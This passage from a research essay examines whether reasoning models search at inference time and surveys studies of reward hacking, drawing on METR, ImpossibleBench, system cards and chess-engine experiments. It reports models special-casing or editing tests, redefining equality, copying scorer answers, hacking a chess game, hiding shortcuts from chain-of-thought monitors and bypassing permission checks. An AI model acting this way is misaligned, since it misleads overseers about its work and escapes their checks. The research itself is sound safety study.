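| As for the chosen move, but keeping the text on its immediate effect | 4.1%, 2.5% and 4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping the text on later moves | 3.7%, 2.1% and 2.4% |

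The discussion of the chosen move clearly affects the choice. However, removing it takes away both the mention of the move and the verdict on it, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of proposing a move from the effect of evaluating it. A better test would keep the mention of the move and reverse the verdict. The models still chose the same move on 40% to 68% of turns even without the discussion, so the remaining text and the board were often enough to produce that choice.

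Text about later moves made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues found the same thing when they tried to predict the models' moves from the extracted trees. One predictor chose the listed move whose immediate result scored best on a simple count of pieces in a row. Another carried values back from positions deeper in the tree, as a chess program does. The simpler predictor fitted every model's moves better. When the two disagreed and one was right, the simpler one was right 1,236 times and the deeper one 512 times.

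In this game, the models appear to search only one move deep. They compare candidate moves and write out longer sequences, but those sequences have little influence on the choice. Ignoring them may be sensible if the model often gets the later positions wrong. The study covers only one game and leaves out the leading closed models because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning.

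### Text that training leaves behind

*Vestigial reasoning in RL* explains that a model might write reasoning it does not use because all tokens in a response share its credit, including those that merely accompany success. Suppose a model must decide on a loan, approval is the rewarded answer, and four of eight responses approve. Those four each have an advantage of +1, and the other four each have −1. If the phrase "stable employment" appears once in each of the four approvals and in one rejection, its advantages sum to +3, so it will become more common even if the model would have approved the loan without it.

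In *Do models say what they learn?*, Andy Arditi and colleagues trained a 7B chat model on a task of this kind. The reward favoured approving every Canadian applicant and rejecting every American, and the model wrote its reasoning before each decision. After training, about 99.5% of its decisions on new applications followed the nationality rule, but it never gave nationality as a reason. In one pair of applications identical except for nationality, expenses exceeded income by $1,090. The model treated this as a minor concern for the Canadian and a serious risk for the American.

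Two further tests seem to conflict on how much the model's decisions depend on its written reasoning. When the researchers made the model answer without reasoning, its decisions still followed the rule 73.6% of the time with the original instructions and 81.3% with instructions that asked only for a recommendation. Guessing would give 50%, so without writing anything the model got roughly half to two-thirds of the way from guessing to always following the rule. The researchers then kept the written reasoning fixed and changed the applicant's nationality in the prompt. About 85% of decisions stayed the same, which means they followed the reasoning and not the new nationality.

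The two results are compatible. Nationality influences how the model writes about the applicant's finances, and that written evaluation then largely determines the decision, as the third premise requires. A person reading the evaluation would conclude that the model was weighing income against expenses, but that is not the standard the model learned.

This may not extend to harder problems, because a network can apply the nationality rule in a single forward pass but cannot solve a competition mathematics problem that way. A commenter on *Vestigial reasoning in RL* also doubted that useless text would persist if training penalized length, and the post's author agreed that such a penalty would probably remove it. DeepSeek-R1 was trained without a length penalty, so its long responses may contain more leftover text than those of models trained to be brief. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science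 of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which should make explanations like this one easier to test.

Most models have little control over their written reasoning, which suggests that it isn't only a performance. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study that gave more than 13 models instructions about their chains of thought, such as to avoid a certain word. Success rates ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek-R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most were below 10%. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers reduced the success rate by more than a factor of ten. However, Cheng (2026) reports in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro has unusually strong control. Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon can often get past a monitor that reads its reasoning, but doing so hurts its performance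 on hard tasks, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Gemini 4 Argon*. That drop in performance is good evidence that the model needs the written reasoning to solve hard problems.

Training can still make what a model writes differ from what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, open discussion stayed about the same.

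The same credit rule explains this. A response that takes a shortcut loses reward only if it mentions the shortcut, so training favours responses that leave it out. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Such a penalty can stop a chain of thought from showing how the model chose its answer, even though the model still chooses it the same way.

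### More tokens and the dispute over o1

OpenAI published a chart showing that o1 did better when it thought longer, and many readers took this as a sign that the model ran some kind of search. Lambert had first thought so too, but in late 2024 he argued the opposite in *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects.

Lambert showed that a developer could produce such a chart without any search, by running the model many times on each problem, grouping the responses by length, and plotting the accuracy of each group. The line would rise if longer responses happened to be right more often. He argued that o1 writes one long chain of thought and that the search took place in training. His team's model Tulu 3 began writing phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in a response after it had been trained on outcome rewards for longer than was useful.

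A commenter on the post described how apparent search could come entirely from training. A developer could generate several answers, pick the best with a reward model, and write chains of thought that start with a worse answer and then "naturally" switch to the better one. A model trained on these chains would learn to write the switch. Its text would show one answer being rejected for another, but the choice would have been made before anyone used the model.

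Lambert was right that a reasoning model doesn't need a tree search or an outside scorer, since DeepSeek soon trained R1-Zero without either. But his argument mainly rules out a search program outside the model. The model might still search within its own text, and Lambert allowed that something like tree search might emerge naturally.

Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, argue that search does emerge within a single chain of thought under the right conditions. They argue that training on many problems can teach a model a general procedure for using computation on a new one. They call this meta-reinforcement learning because what the model learns is a way of working towards a solution. It depends on the model being better at checking answers than at producing them. Responses with more rounds of proposing, checking and revising then end correctly more often, so training reinforces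 them and responses get longer.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose each attempt is right 30% of the time, and the model's check accepts every right answer but also accepts 20% of wrong ones. An attempt is then wrong and rejected with probability $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$, in which case the model tries again. If it has room for $k$ independent attempts and gives the last one when it runs out of room, its final answer is right with probability

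$$0.3 \times \frac{1 - 0.56^k}{0.44}$$

Accuracy is 30% with one attempt, 47% with two, 61% with four and 68% with eight, where it nearly stops rising. Accuracy improves with more tokens because of the check, and errors in the check limit the improvement. If the check accepted right and wrong answers equally often, accuracy would stay at 30% however much the model wrote.

In Setlur and Kumar's view, a model that has learned the procedure should solve more problems when it can write longer responses than it ever wrote in training. They report this improvement in their own work, and it is hard to explain by stored answers alone. They also accept that reinforcement learning often only sharpens the base model, especially when training responses must stay under about 8,000 tokens, the problems are all of one kind, and the reward is pass or fail. Under those conditions, the model can most easily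 earn more reward by repeating responses that have already succeeded.

Varying the amount of reasoning directly gives better evidence than sorting responses by length. Chen and colleagues ran one model, GPT-OSS-120B, at two settings of reasoning effort. At the higher setting, the model considered more positions and won more games of four-in-a-row. The weights were the same, so the gain must have come from what the model did at inference time. Across all the models, the number of first moves a model considered predicted its win rate, but how many moves ahead it looked did not. This again suggests a broad, shallow search, though a higher effort setting may also change other aspects of the reasoning.

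Extending a chain of thought doesn't always improve the answer. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model answered a problem, had to continue from the word "Wait", and then answered again. On some problems, a few rounds of this raised the pass rate from under 5% to nearly 100%. On others, the rate fell or stayed the same. The extra text moved probability from some answers to others, but not always toward the correct one.

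A model may also do better by starting afresh than by revising. Qin and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, compared backtracking within one response with best-of-n over separate responses. Backtracking did worse on Countdown and better on Sudoku. One reason they give is that training on fixed examples of search can leave a model stuck with a poor strategy. A model might therefore be searching and still gain less from extra tokens than if it had used them for best-of-n.

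Lambert's account and Setlur and Kumar's are easier to reconcile than the argument over the word "search" suggests, because training can involve a great deal of trying and selecting, and it can select a procedure that itself tries and selects on each new problem. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues built such a procedure on a small scale. For large reasoning models, there is good evidence that extra deliberation improves results, but the evidence that written comparisons cause the improvement comes mostly from games and puzzles.

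### The model's own judgement and outside tests

A reasoning model usually has to judge candidates without access to the reward. This hardly matters in the Countdown example, because the target is in the prompt and the model can compare its result with 36. A mathematics question gives no such target, so the model has to rely on the standard it learned in training. It can accept a wrong answer because the answer resembles ones that passed in training, and further reasoning may only increase its confidence in that answer.

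The situation changes when the model can run tests. Suppose a coding agent writes a function that fails 3 of 10 tests. Its first edit leaves one failure. Its second causes four, so the agent restores the version with one failure and tries a different edit, which passes all 10. The successive versions are the candidates, a program outside the network evaluates them, and the result determines whether the agent keeps a version, changes it or goes back. The first three premises hold, and anyone can confirm them from a log of the agent's actions. Researchers could also test the third directly by giving the agent false test results and checking whether its edits change.

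Some coding work is closer to what Demski calls control, because the agent repeatedly repairs one version without comparing it with another. If the agent restores an earlier version because it scored better, it is doing selection.

This way of working is now common, and rising output limits allow more of it. The Indian Express reports in *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* that Google trained the model to detect, verify and fix software flaws on its own, and raised its output limit from 64,000 tokens to one million. A single run can therefore include many rounds of editing and testing.

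The claim that a reasoning model searches while in use is much better supported for coding agents of this kind than for models that only write text. The search selects for whatever the tests measure, so an edit that passes all ten tests without fixing the function will end the search as a real repair would, unless the agent rejects the edit for other reasons.

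## Reward hacking and special-casing of tests in reasoning models

A coding agent that stops at the first edit that passes its tests will sometimes choose one that passes without solving the problem. Researchers have recorded many such cases in reasoning models. The circumstances of each case give some evidence of whether the model found the exploit while working on the task or learned the habit in training.

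### What each category predicts about gaming

A reasoning model may game tests by repeating tricks that training rewarded. Alternatively, it may search at inference time for whatever scores well on the current task and sometimes find an exploit.

| | Stored habit | Search during use |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the exploit | The same few tricks on many tasks | Tricks that depend on how this scorer works |
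| Where it earns nothing | Continues | Stops |
| Timing | Early, with little deliberation | After other approaches have scored badly |
| Visible scorer | Matters mainly as a trigger | Matters a great deal, since it supplies the evaluation |
| One exploit blocked | The model tries the same thing anyway | The model finds another |

Two of these signs are weaker evidence than they seem. A language model fits its code to the task wherever the idea for an exploit came from, so an exploit counts as specific only if the approach itself depends on the scorer. A visible scorer also creates opportunities for exploits under either account, because a model can copy an expected answer only if it can access it.

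If a model behaves differently when its instructions change, that also doesn't show whether it is following a learned policy or searching at inference time. A learned policy's output depends on the prompt, and a search can take its criterion for success from the prompt. Instructions still matter because some apparent gaming may come from neither. The model may have misread the task, or the task may have allowed what it did.

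The two categories can also combine. Training could give a model a general tendency to exploit the scorer, and the model could then work out how to do so on each task.

### Special-casing after repeated failures

According to Anthropic's system card, Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually special-cased tests after trying several general solutions, running the tests and debugging the failures. After repeated failures, it sometimes wrote a separate branch for the tests that still failed, or changed the tests to match its output. This tended to happen when the model could not find a complete solution, when edge cases did not fit a general one, or when the tests had conflicting requirements. The card describes the behaviour as infrequent in normal use but gives no rates.

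This loop of editing and testing is a search, with the tests used to evaluate each attempt. But the final step, returning the value a test expects, is a generic trick that works against almost any visible test and doesn't require studying the scorer. Anthropic traced this behaviour to reward hacking in training. The case therefore fits both categories, because the model learned the fallback in training and decides when to use it based on test results at inference time.

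Conflicting tests are a partial exception. If two tests require incompatible results, no general solution can pass both, and a special case may be the only way to do what the user literally asked.

User testing had missed the behaviour, which Anthropic found by running automated classifiers over training transcripts. This supports the hope that developers can find stored strategies by examining training. In the next generation, hard-coding of expected values fell by an average of 67% in Claude Opus 4 and 69% in Claude Sonnet 4, according to the later card that Taucher quoted.

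In another experiment in the Claude 3.7 card, Anthropic asked multiple-choice questions with and without a clue to a particular answer, and kept the cases in which the clue switched the model to that answer. One clue was a piece of grading code that contained the answer. The model acknowledged this clue in its chain of thought in 0% of cases on both question sets, but acknowledged a clue described as coming from unauthorized access in 52% and 42%. The grading code changed the answer without any failed attempts or written comparison of options, which looks more like a stored response than a search. The model might also have simply used the information available, since nobody had told it to ignore the code. Either way, a chain of thought that doesn't mention gaming is poor evidence that none took place.

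### o3 with the scorer in view

METR, an organisation that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, found much higher rates of reward hacking on tasks where the model could read the scoring program. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) covers an early version of OpenAI's o3 on two task suites, HCAST (mostly software tasks) and RE-Bench (AI research engineering).

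| Tasks | Gamed runs | All runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST, all tasks | 8 | 1,087 | 0.7% |
| RE-Bench, all tasks counted | 39 | 128 | 30.4% |
| RE-Bench: speed up a model-training program | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| RE-Bench: build a system that solves coding-contest problems | 12 | 28 | 42.9% |
| RE-Bench: speed up a calculation on a graphics chip | 6 | 24 | 25.0% |

METR reported that o3 hacked its reward more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench as on HCAST (the raw counts give about 41). It suggested that this was because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to think of bypassing it. A model searching at inference time would hack more where hacking is easier, but if seeing the function prompted the idea, it may have triggered a habit learned in training.

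RE-Bench tasks are also harder than HCAST tasks and used different supporting software. To find gaming, METR read every run by hand in the three RE-Bench tasks listed above, but relied on another model to flag suspicious runs on HCAST. One task supplied more than half of the RE-Bench cases. Without it, the RE-Bench rate is 18 in 107, or 17%, which is still about 23 times the HCAST rate.

The exploits are the best evidence for search at inference time. On the graphics-chip task, one of o3's programs found the correct answer that the scorer had already computed, returned it as its own, and interfered with the timing. In another run, o3 redefined equality so that every comparison with the correct answer succeeded. Both exploits depended on how the particular scorer worked, so a habit of writing out expected values would not have produced them.

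On the coding-contest task, o3's behaviour looks more like a habit learned in training than a search at inference time. In many runs, o3 wrongly assumed that the environment contained the answers to the contest problems and wrote code to read them. METR counted these runs as gaming because training seemed likely to have instilled the behaviour. A single check for answers would prove little, since a search can also look in places that turn out to be empty. But o3 wrote solutions that relied on answers it had never seen, which is harder to explain as a response to the task and is the clearest sign of habit in METR's findings.

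The timing of o3's plans to game the task also somewhat favours habit as the explanation. METR ran the model-training task 20 times with the original prompt and 20 times with each of four added instructions, and counted how often o3's first output already described such a plan.

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to game the task |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
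| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs in each row, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Unlike Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 was planning to game the task before any honest attempt had failed. However, o3 could have reasoned at length out of view before its first output, and it could have searched then. In a pilot with OpenAI, METR read hidden reasoning that a classifier had flagged and found that it discussed the exploits in much the same terms as the visible output.

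METR also asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics-chip task followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. Misunderstanding cannot explain that case, although on some other tasks o3 reliably answered that its plan was what the user wanted. METR acknowledges that models may treat such tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge.

The ten answers do not settle whether o3 was acting from habit or searching. o3 could judge its plan by what the user wanted, but that judgement did not decide what it did. A search guided by the score would produce this behaviour, and so would a habit that involved no evaluation. METR leans towards training as the explanation. It points out that a model receives no reward for its score in these tests, so gaming them is evidence of something learned where scores did bring reward. The o3 results fit a combination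 of training and search better than either one alone, with the tendency to attack scorers learned in training and the specific exploits worked out during the task from the scorer at hand.

### A chess engine too strong to beat

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) told models to win at chess against a strong engine. The models had command-line access to the computer running the game, so they could interfere with the game as well as play it. Reasoning models, including o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, often interfered without being prompted to. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were not trained to write long chains of thought, did so only after being told that normal play would not work.

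This is one of the better cases for search, because honest play had almost no chance and the exploit depended on how the experimenters had set up the game. The hint also supports search, since it supplied a conclusion that the reasoning models could reach for themselves, that ordinary moves would fail and they should try something else. But training on tasks with exploitable environments could also have taught the reasoning models to inspect the environment first, and they differ from GPT-4o in both their training and their deliberation.

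The case counts as specification gaming because most people would understand a request to win at chess as a request to play chess. But an instruction to win does not explicitly require legal moves, so a model might treat the exercise as a computer security puzzle. The case may therefore be weak evidence of what the model would do under clearer rules.

### Tests that contradict the specification

It is often hard to tell whether a program that passes its tests solves the task or just exploits the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by altering the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification. If a function should return 4 for a certain input, a "one-off" version changes the test to expect 5, and a "conflicting" version requires both 4 and 5. Any program that passes must violate the specification, so the pass rate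 measures how often models game the tests.

The benchmark has 103 algorithm problems and 349 repairs to real software projects, each in both versions. Models could normally read and edit the tests, and could submit up to 10 times with feedback. With strict instructions, GPT-5 gamed 76% of the one-off software repairs but only 2.9% of the one-off algorithm problems. The conflicting versions show how much the conditions matter:

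| Tasks and conditions | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs, strict instructions | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| Software repairs, looser instructions | 66% | – | 55% |
| Software repairs, strict instructions and an option to stop | 9% | 12% | little change |
| Algorithm problems, looser instructions | over 85% | over 85% | – |
| Algorithm problems, strict instructions | 1% | 33% | – |

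All the instructions prohibited changing the tests. The strict ones also told the model not to tailor its code to the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

Ambiguity explains part of this behavior. A programmer who finds that a test and a specification disagree may reasonably wonder which is outdated, and the loosest instructions asked the model to pass all the tests. Without that request, GPT-5 and o3 still had gaming rates above 85%, so the request was not the cause. Telling GPT-5 what to do about a faulty test nearly eliminated gaming on the algorithm problems, which suggests that most of it came from the model's default way of handling contradictions. The same kind of instruction was much less effective on software repairs, where a contradiction may be harder to recognize. In one repair, Claude Opus 4.1 justified following the faulty test as maintaining backward compatibility,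 and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

How models gamed the tests varied by developer, even on identical tasks. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, doing so in more than 79% of their gamed passes on the conflicting software repairs. GPT-5 and o3 used four methods, each accounting for more than 14% of their gamed passes: editing tests, special-casing, redefining equality, and keeping a hidden record so that the same input gave different results on different calls. This difference suggests that each model learned its own set of methods in training, since models searching freely for anything that passed would be expected to use more similar methods. METR also saw o3 redefine equality, so even an exploit that looks inventive on one task may come from a small set of methods.

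Blocking a model's most-used exploit tests this more directly. When Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, gaming fell especially sharply for Claude Opus 4.1, whose main method was editing them. If the model had been searching for any way to pass, it should have switched to special-casing more often. The evidence is limited because the researchers enforced the block by restoring the original tests at scoring. The model could not see the block from the start, so in some runs it may have made its usual edit and failed. Hiding the tests brought gaming close to zero, which is expected whether gaming is a habit or a search, because a model cannot produce an expected value that contradicts the specification without seeing it.

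Allowing several submissions with feedback, instead of one, raised gaming on conflicting software repairs only from 33% to 38%, averaged over all the models. That is well below the 98% that ten submissions would reach if each had an independent 33% chance of being gamed successfully, though attempts at the same task are far from independent. An agent with one submission could still run the tests on its own beforehand, so the true effect of seeing the score is probably larger than five points. But the small rise suggests that whether a run ends in gaming depends more on the model and the task than on repeated rejection.

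Models gamed the impossible version of a software repair more often when the original repair was easier, which also seems to conflict with the idea that models game tests as a last resort. Zhong and colleagues suggest that gaming a difficult repair still requires understanding the code. Because the impossible versions have no honest solution, difficulty cannot push a model away from one, and it mainly reflects how hard the exploit is to build.

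An option to stop also sharply reduced gaming on software repairs, at least for OpenAI's models. GPT-5's gaming rate fell from 54% to 9% when it was given strict instructions and a phrase it could submit to request human help. Much of its gaming had therefore depended on a setup that kept returning failures and asking for another submission. This result fits both search at inference time and optimization in training. A search selects from the available options, so the new option could displace the exploit. The change would also weaken a habit that training had tied to the submit-and-retry format.

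### Guessing and checking answers to science problems

Models can also take shortcuts when they see no tests. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined solutions to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems for "solution hacking". They use this term for reaching the correct answer by guessing, enumeration or numerical search when the problem required a derivation. They prompted the models to reason step by step and did not mention shortcuts. A panel of language models judged each solution.

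| Problems | All models tested | Strongest version of each model family |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook problems | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Competition problems | 28.3% | 16.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions | 37.4% | 26.3% |

The right-hand column gives the fairer comparison, because Ren and colleagues gave the textbook problems only to strong models. These rates include shortcuts that led to wrong answers. Among answers marked correct on the two harder sets, the panel judged that 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 44.1% of GPT-4.1's relied on a shortcut.

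The exact rates are uncertain because, compared with expert labels on 300 solutions, the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. With those error rates, the panel would overcount shortcuts in any set of problems where the true rate was below about 30%, because false alarms would outnumber missed shortcuts. The reported rates are therefore not always lower bounds, although Ren and colleagues treat them that way because the panel found fewer shortcuts than the experts did. False alarms must be much rarer on textbook problems, where the reported rate was only 2.2%. The rise with difficulty is probably real, but some of it may occur because the judges find hard solutions harder to follow.

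One example problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of primes until a product matched. This is entirely search at inference time. It is less clearly a hack, because every whole number has only one prime factorization, so a match proves the answer. The only objection is that the problem's author wanted a different method, which the prompt did not ask for.

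Most of the shortcuts in physics and chemistry relied on guessing rather than this kind of search. In physics, 66% involved guessing a formula, and in chemistry 60% involved guessing an answer, often from memory, and checking that it was consistent with the information given. A recalled guess is closer to amortized optimization, and the check that follows may examine only one candidate. In one solution, the model explicitly chose to guess, writing "I will bet on a small solution I missed".

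Guess-and-check is therefore evidence of both search and recall, but very little evidence that a model searches for exploits, because the models couldn't see the grading and checked their guesses against the problem's conditions. Outcome-based reinforcement learning could still have encouraged the behaviour, since a guessed answer that matches the key earns the same reward as a derived one. However, the behaviour is not limited to reasoning models. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI did not train as a reasoning model, took shortcuts most often, in 60.4% of its solutions.

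Ren and colleagues also tried forbidding the shortcuts and letting models decline to answer. On hard problems, the strictest version reduced the share of solutions with shortcuts from 22.3% to 6.9%, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The models declined to answer 22.5% of the problems, up from none. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%. The models mostly declined to answer where they would otherwise have taken a shortcut, so guessing seems to be a fallback for when derivation fails. Search at inference time would also turn to guessing at that point, but a habit learned in training could produce the same behavior.

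### Rates reported in 2026

Developers now run their own impossible-task tests. Anthropic included one in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). *Section 4a*, an online summary of the card, gives the rates for that model and Claude Opus 4.6, and All Things How, a technology site, gives them for Claude Opus 4.7.

| Model | Gaming on impossible coding tasks | With an instruction against gaming |
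|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Without an instruction not to game the tests, the models' rates of gaming barely differ. These rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test with as few as 40 runs, so a gap of 7.5 points may not mean much. The models differ more in their response to the instruction, which reduced gaming by about a sixth in Opus 4.6, nearly half in Mythos Preview and almost three-quarters in Opus 4.7. On tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, also with an instruction against gaming, Mythos Preview's rate was 3.8% and Opus 4.6's was 31.6%.

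This pattern is hard to assign to either category. Training may have left the habit in place but made it depend more on the prompt, or the models may be searching as before but giving more weight to the instruction when they choose a solution. Ambiguity is now a less convincing explanation for the older model, Opus 4.6, because it gamed more than a third of the tasks even after being directly told not to.

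Reported rates in ordinary use are far lower, but they are not directly comparable with the 37.5% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or started other agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. It did so to finish the user's task. This figure concerns a different behaviour and counts all monitored work, most of which presumably gave the model no reason to work around anything.

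Benchmarks built from real bugs allow another kind of shortcut, because the fix may already be available online or in the project's history. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by the coding company Cursor of Claude Opus 4.8, run at maximum effort on SWE-bench Pro. The audit found that the model had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successful solutions instead of working one out. Its score dropped sharply when Cursor blocked access to the project's history and restricted internet access.

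Finding a fix this way is searching in the everyday sense, but the case fits neither category well as evidence about gaming. Programmers routinely look up how others solved a problem, and a base model could have learned to do so from their writing. It counts as gaming only because the benchmark is supposed to measure whether the model can produce the fix itself, and the model may have had no information indicating this.

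A case from the Mythos Preview card shows selection by score much more clearly. *Reward Hacking*, another page of the same online summary, describes the model running unchanged code repeatedly until it got a lucky measurement. This is best-of-n sampling in which the samples differ only by noise, so more attempts give a better score for the same program. Training may well have produced the tendency to do this, but the selection itself happened while the model was in use.

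## How much of the gaming comes from training and how much from deliberation

A model that reruns unchanged code until it gets a lucky measurement is selecting among results at inference time. That does not tell us whether the same model would have done so without reinforcement learning, or with less room to deliberate. To find out, researchers have to vary either the training or the amount of deliberation and hold the other fixed.

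### Two causes and four conditions

The full comparison needs a gaming rate $g$ for each of four conditions:

| | Little deliberation | Much deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| **Before reinforcement learning for reasoning** | $g_{00}$: a chat model answers at once | $g_{01}$: the same chat model works at length, perhaps over several attempts |
| **After reinforcement learning for reasoning** | $g_{10}$: the reasoning model answers at low effort | $g_{11}$: the reasoning model answers at high effort |

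The difference between the top left and the bottom right is the sum of a training effect and a deliberation effect:

$$g_{11} - g_{00} = (g_{10} - g_{00}) + (g_{11} - g_{10})$$

We can equally well split the increase by going through $g_{01}$, which may give a different answer. Suppose the gaming rate is 5% without deliberation and 8% with it before training, and 12% and 20% after training. Of the 15-point total increase, the first route attributes 7 points to training and 8 to deliberation, while the second attributes 12 to training and 3 to deliberation. The routes disagree because 5 points of gaming appear only when both causes are present, so there is no single answer to how much comes from each. This would happen if training taught a model to look for exploits and the model needed long reasoning to find them.

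Researchers have so far filled in parts of this table, with different models and tasks for different parts.

### Four models before and after training

The broadest comparison is *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026). It counts an action as gaming if the action scores highly on the evaluation but is not what the developers or users intended. Most of the eight settings take little skill to exploit, so that the comparison can also measure whether weaker models are inclined to game.

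| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Leaving out the link to a rating form more often with hostile customers than with friendly ones |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Telling the user to ignore a message about a replacement email assistant more often than one about a replacement Slack assistant |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
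| Easy coding problems | Passing every test, including one that is wrong |
| Hard coding problems | The same, on harder problems |
| Multiple choice, score revealed | Choosing a wrong answer after being told that it will score well |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choosing a misaligned action that brings high reward |

They ran these settings on four pairs of open models, with the second in each pair trained further from the first: DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two versions of OLMo 3 32B. The later model gamed more in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. These are relative increases, so a 170% rise would take a model from gaming 10% of the time to 27%. Averaged over the models, gaming rose in all but one of the settings. It rose by 301%, to about four times the earlier rate, in the three coding settings (which include data entry),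 and by 43% in the other five.

The larger rise in gaming on coding tasks is consistent with the training, since the later models were all trained on mathematics and programming problems with automatic checks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out two possible explanations. The models may have been rewarded for gaming similar tasks during training, or they may have learned harmless ways of reasoning that lead to gaming when a test is faulty.

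Some of the rise is also due to greater ability. The earlier models often made too little progress on data entry to have a chance to game it. The multiple-choice settings largely avoid this problem, because any model that can read the options can pick the rewarded one.

A more basic difficulty is that the later models also deliberate much longer, so most of the pairs compare the top left of the two-by-two table with the bottom right and cannot separate the effects of training and deliberation. OLMo is the exception, because its earlier version had already learned to write long chains of thought by imitating QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Its two versions therefore differ least in deliberation, and they had the smallest rise, 32%. Long reasoning may account for much of the rise in the other pairs. Alternatively, OLMo may have picked up gaming habits from the models it imitated, which would leave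 less for its own reinforcement learning to add. No pair isolates reinforcement learning cleanly, because the later OLMo had also been through preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse responses, and R1's training included imitation too.

Results for Gemini suggest that imitation can produce most of a model's behavior on safety tests. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* describes versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that received only supervised fine-tuning after pre-training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example responses. On a range of safety tests, these versions behaved much like the released models, which had also had reinforcement learning. One test measured how often the model cheated when asked to speed up a program timed by a script it could not edit.

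This is evidence against the view that reinforcement learning drives gaming, though the researchers limit the claim to Gemini. It is also unclear where the example responses came from. If earlier reasoning models wrote some of them, supervised fine-tuning could pass on habits that reinforcement learning had created in those models.

### The same model at low and high effort

Changing a trained model's reasoning effort leaves its weights fixed, which corresponds to moving along the bottom row of the table. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues varied reasoning effort in six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For the two Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort meant 2,480 reasoning tokens and high effort meant 16,000. The other three models had named effort settings.

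They had reasons to expect either result. If models game on impulse but reason in well-meaning ways, more reasoning should reduce gaming by giving them a chance to reconsider. If models work out how to game by reasoning, more reasoning should increase it.

Overall, all six models gamed more at high effort than at low effort. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's models, and the error bars overlapped for three of the six models. If effort made no difference, six independent models would all move in this direction only once in 64 times, but these models faced the same settings, so the evidence is weaker than that. Each model also gamed less with more reasoning in at least one setting. In the sales setting, the Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales at high effort, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more.

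The two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, depart from the simple trend in another way: they gamed at least as much with reasoning switched off as at any other setting. Gaming that needs no written reasoning looks like a response learned in training, and a little reasoning may have been enough to correct some of it. The Claude models also gamed the least overall, so their result may not apply to models that game more.

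The effort setting changes more than the amount of deliberation, because developers train models to respond to it. At low effort, a model may follow different habits as well as use fewer tokens. Switching reasoning off may put a Claude model into a mode that its developer trained separately. High effort also makes a model more capable, so it may succeed at exploits that it would try but fail to carry out at low effort.

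Sorting a model's ordinary responses by length would be a worse test, since task difficulty affects both length and gaming. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports an experiment with five models on Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle, each at five levels of difficulty and each with a planted exploit. Gaming rose steadily with difficulty for most models and games. Hard puzzles also tend to draw out more reasoning, so the longest responses would contain the most gaming even if length had no effect on it. (ImpossibleBench showed the opposite pattern, but its altered tasks had no honest solution.)

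### Reasoning about graders during o3's training

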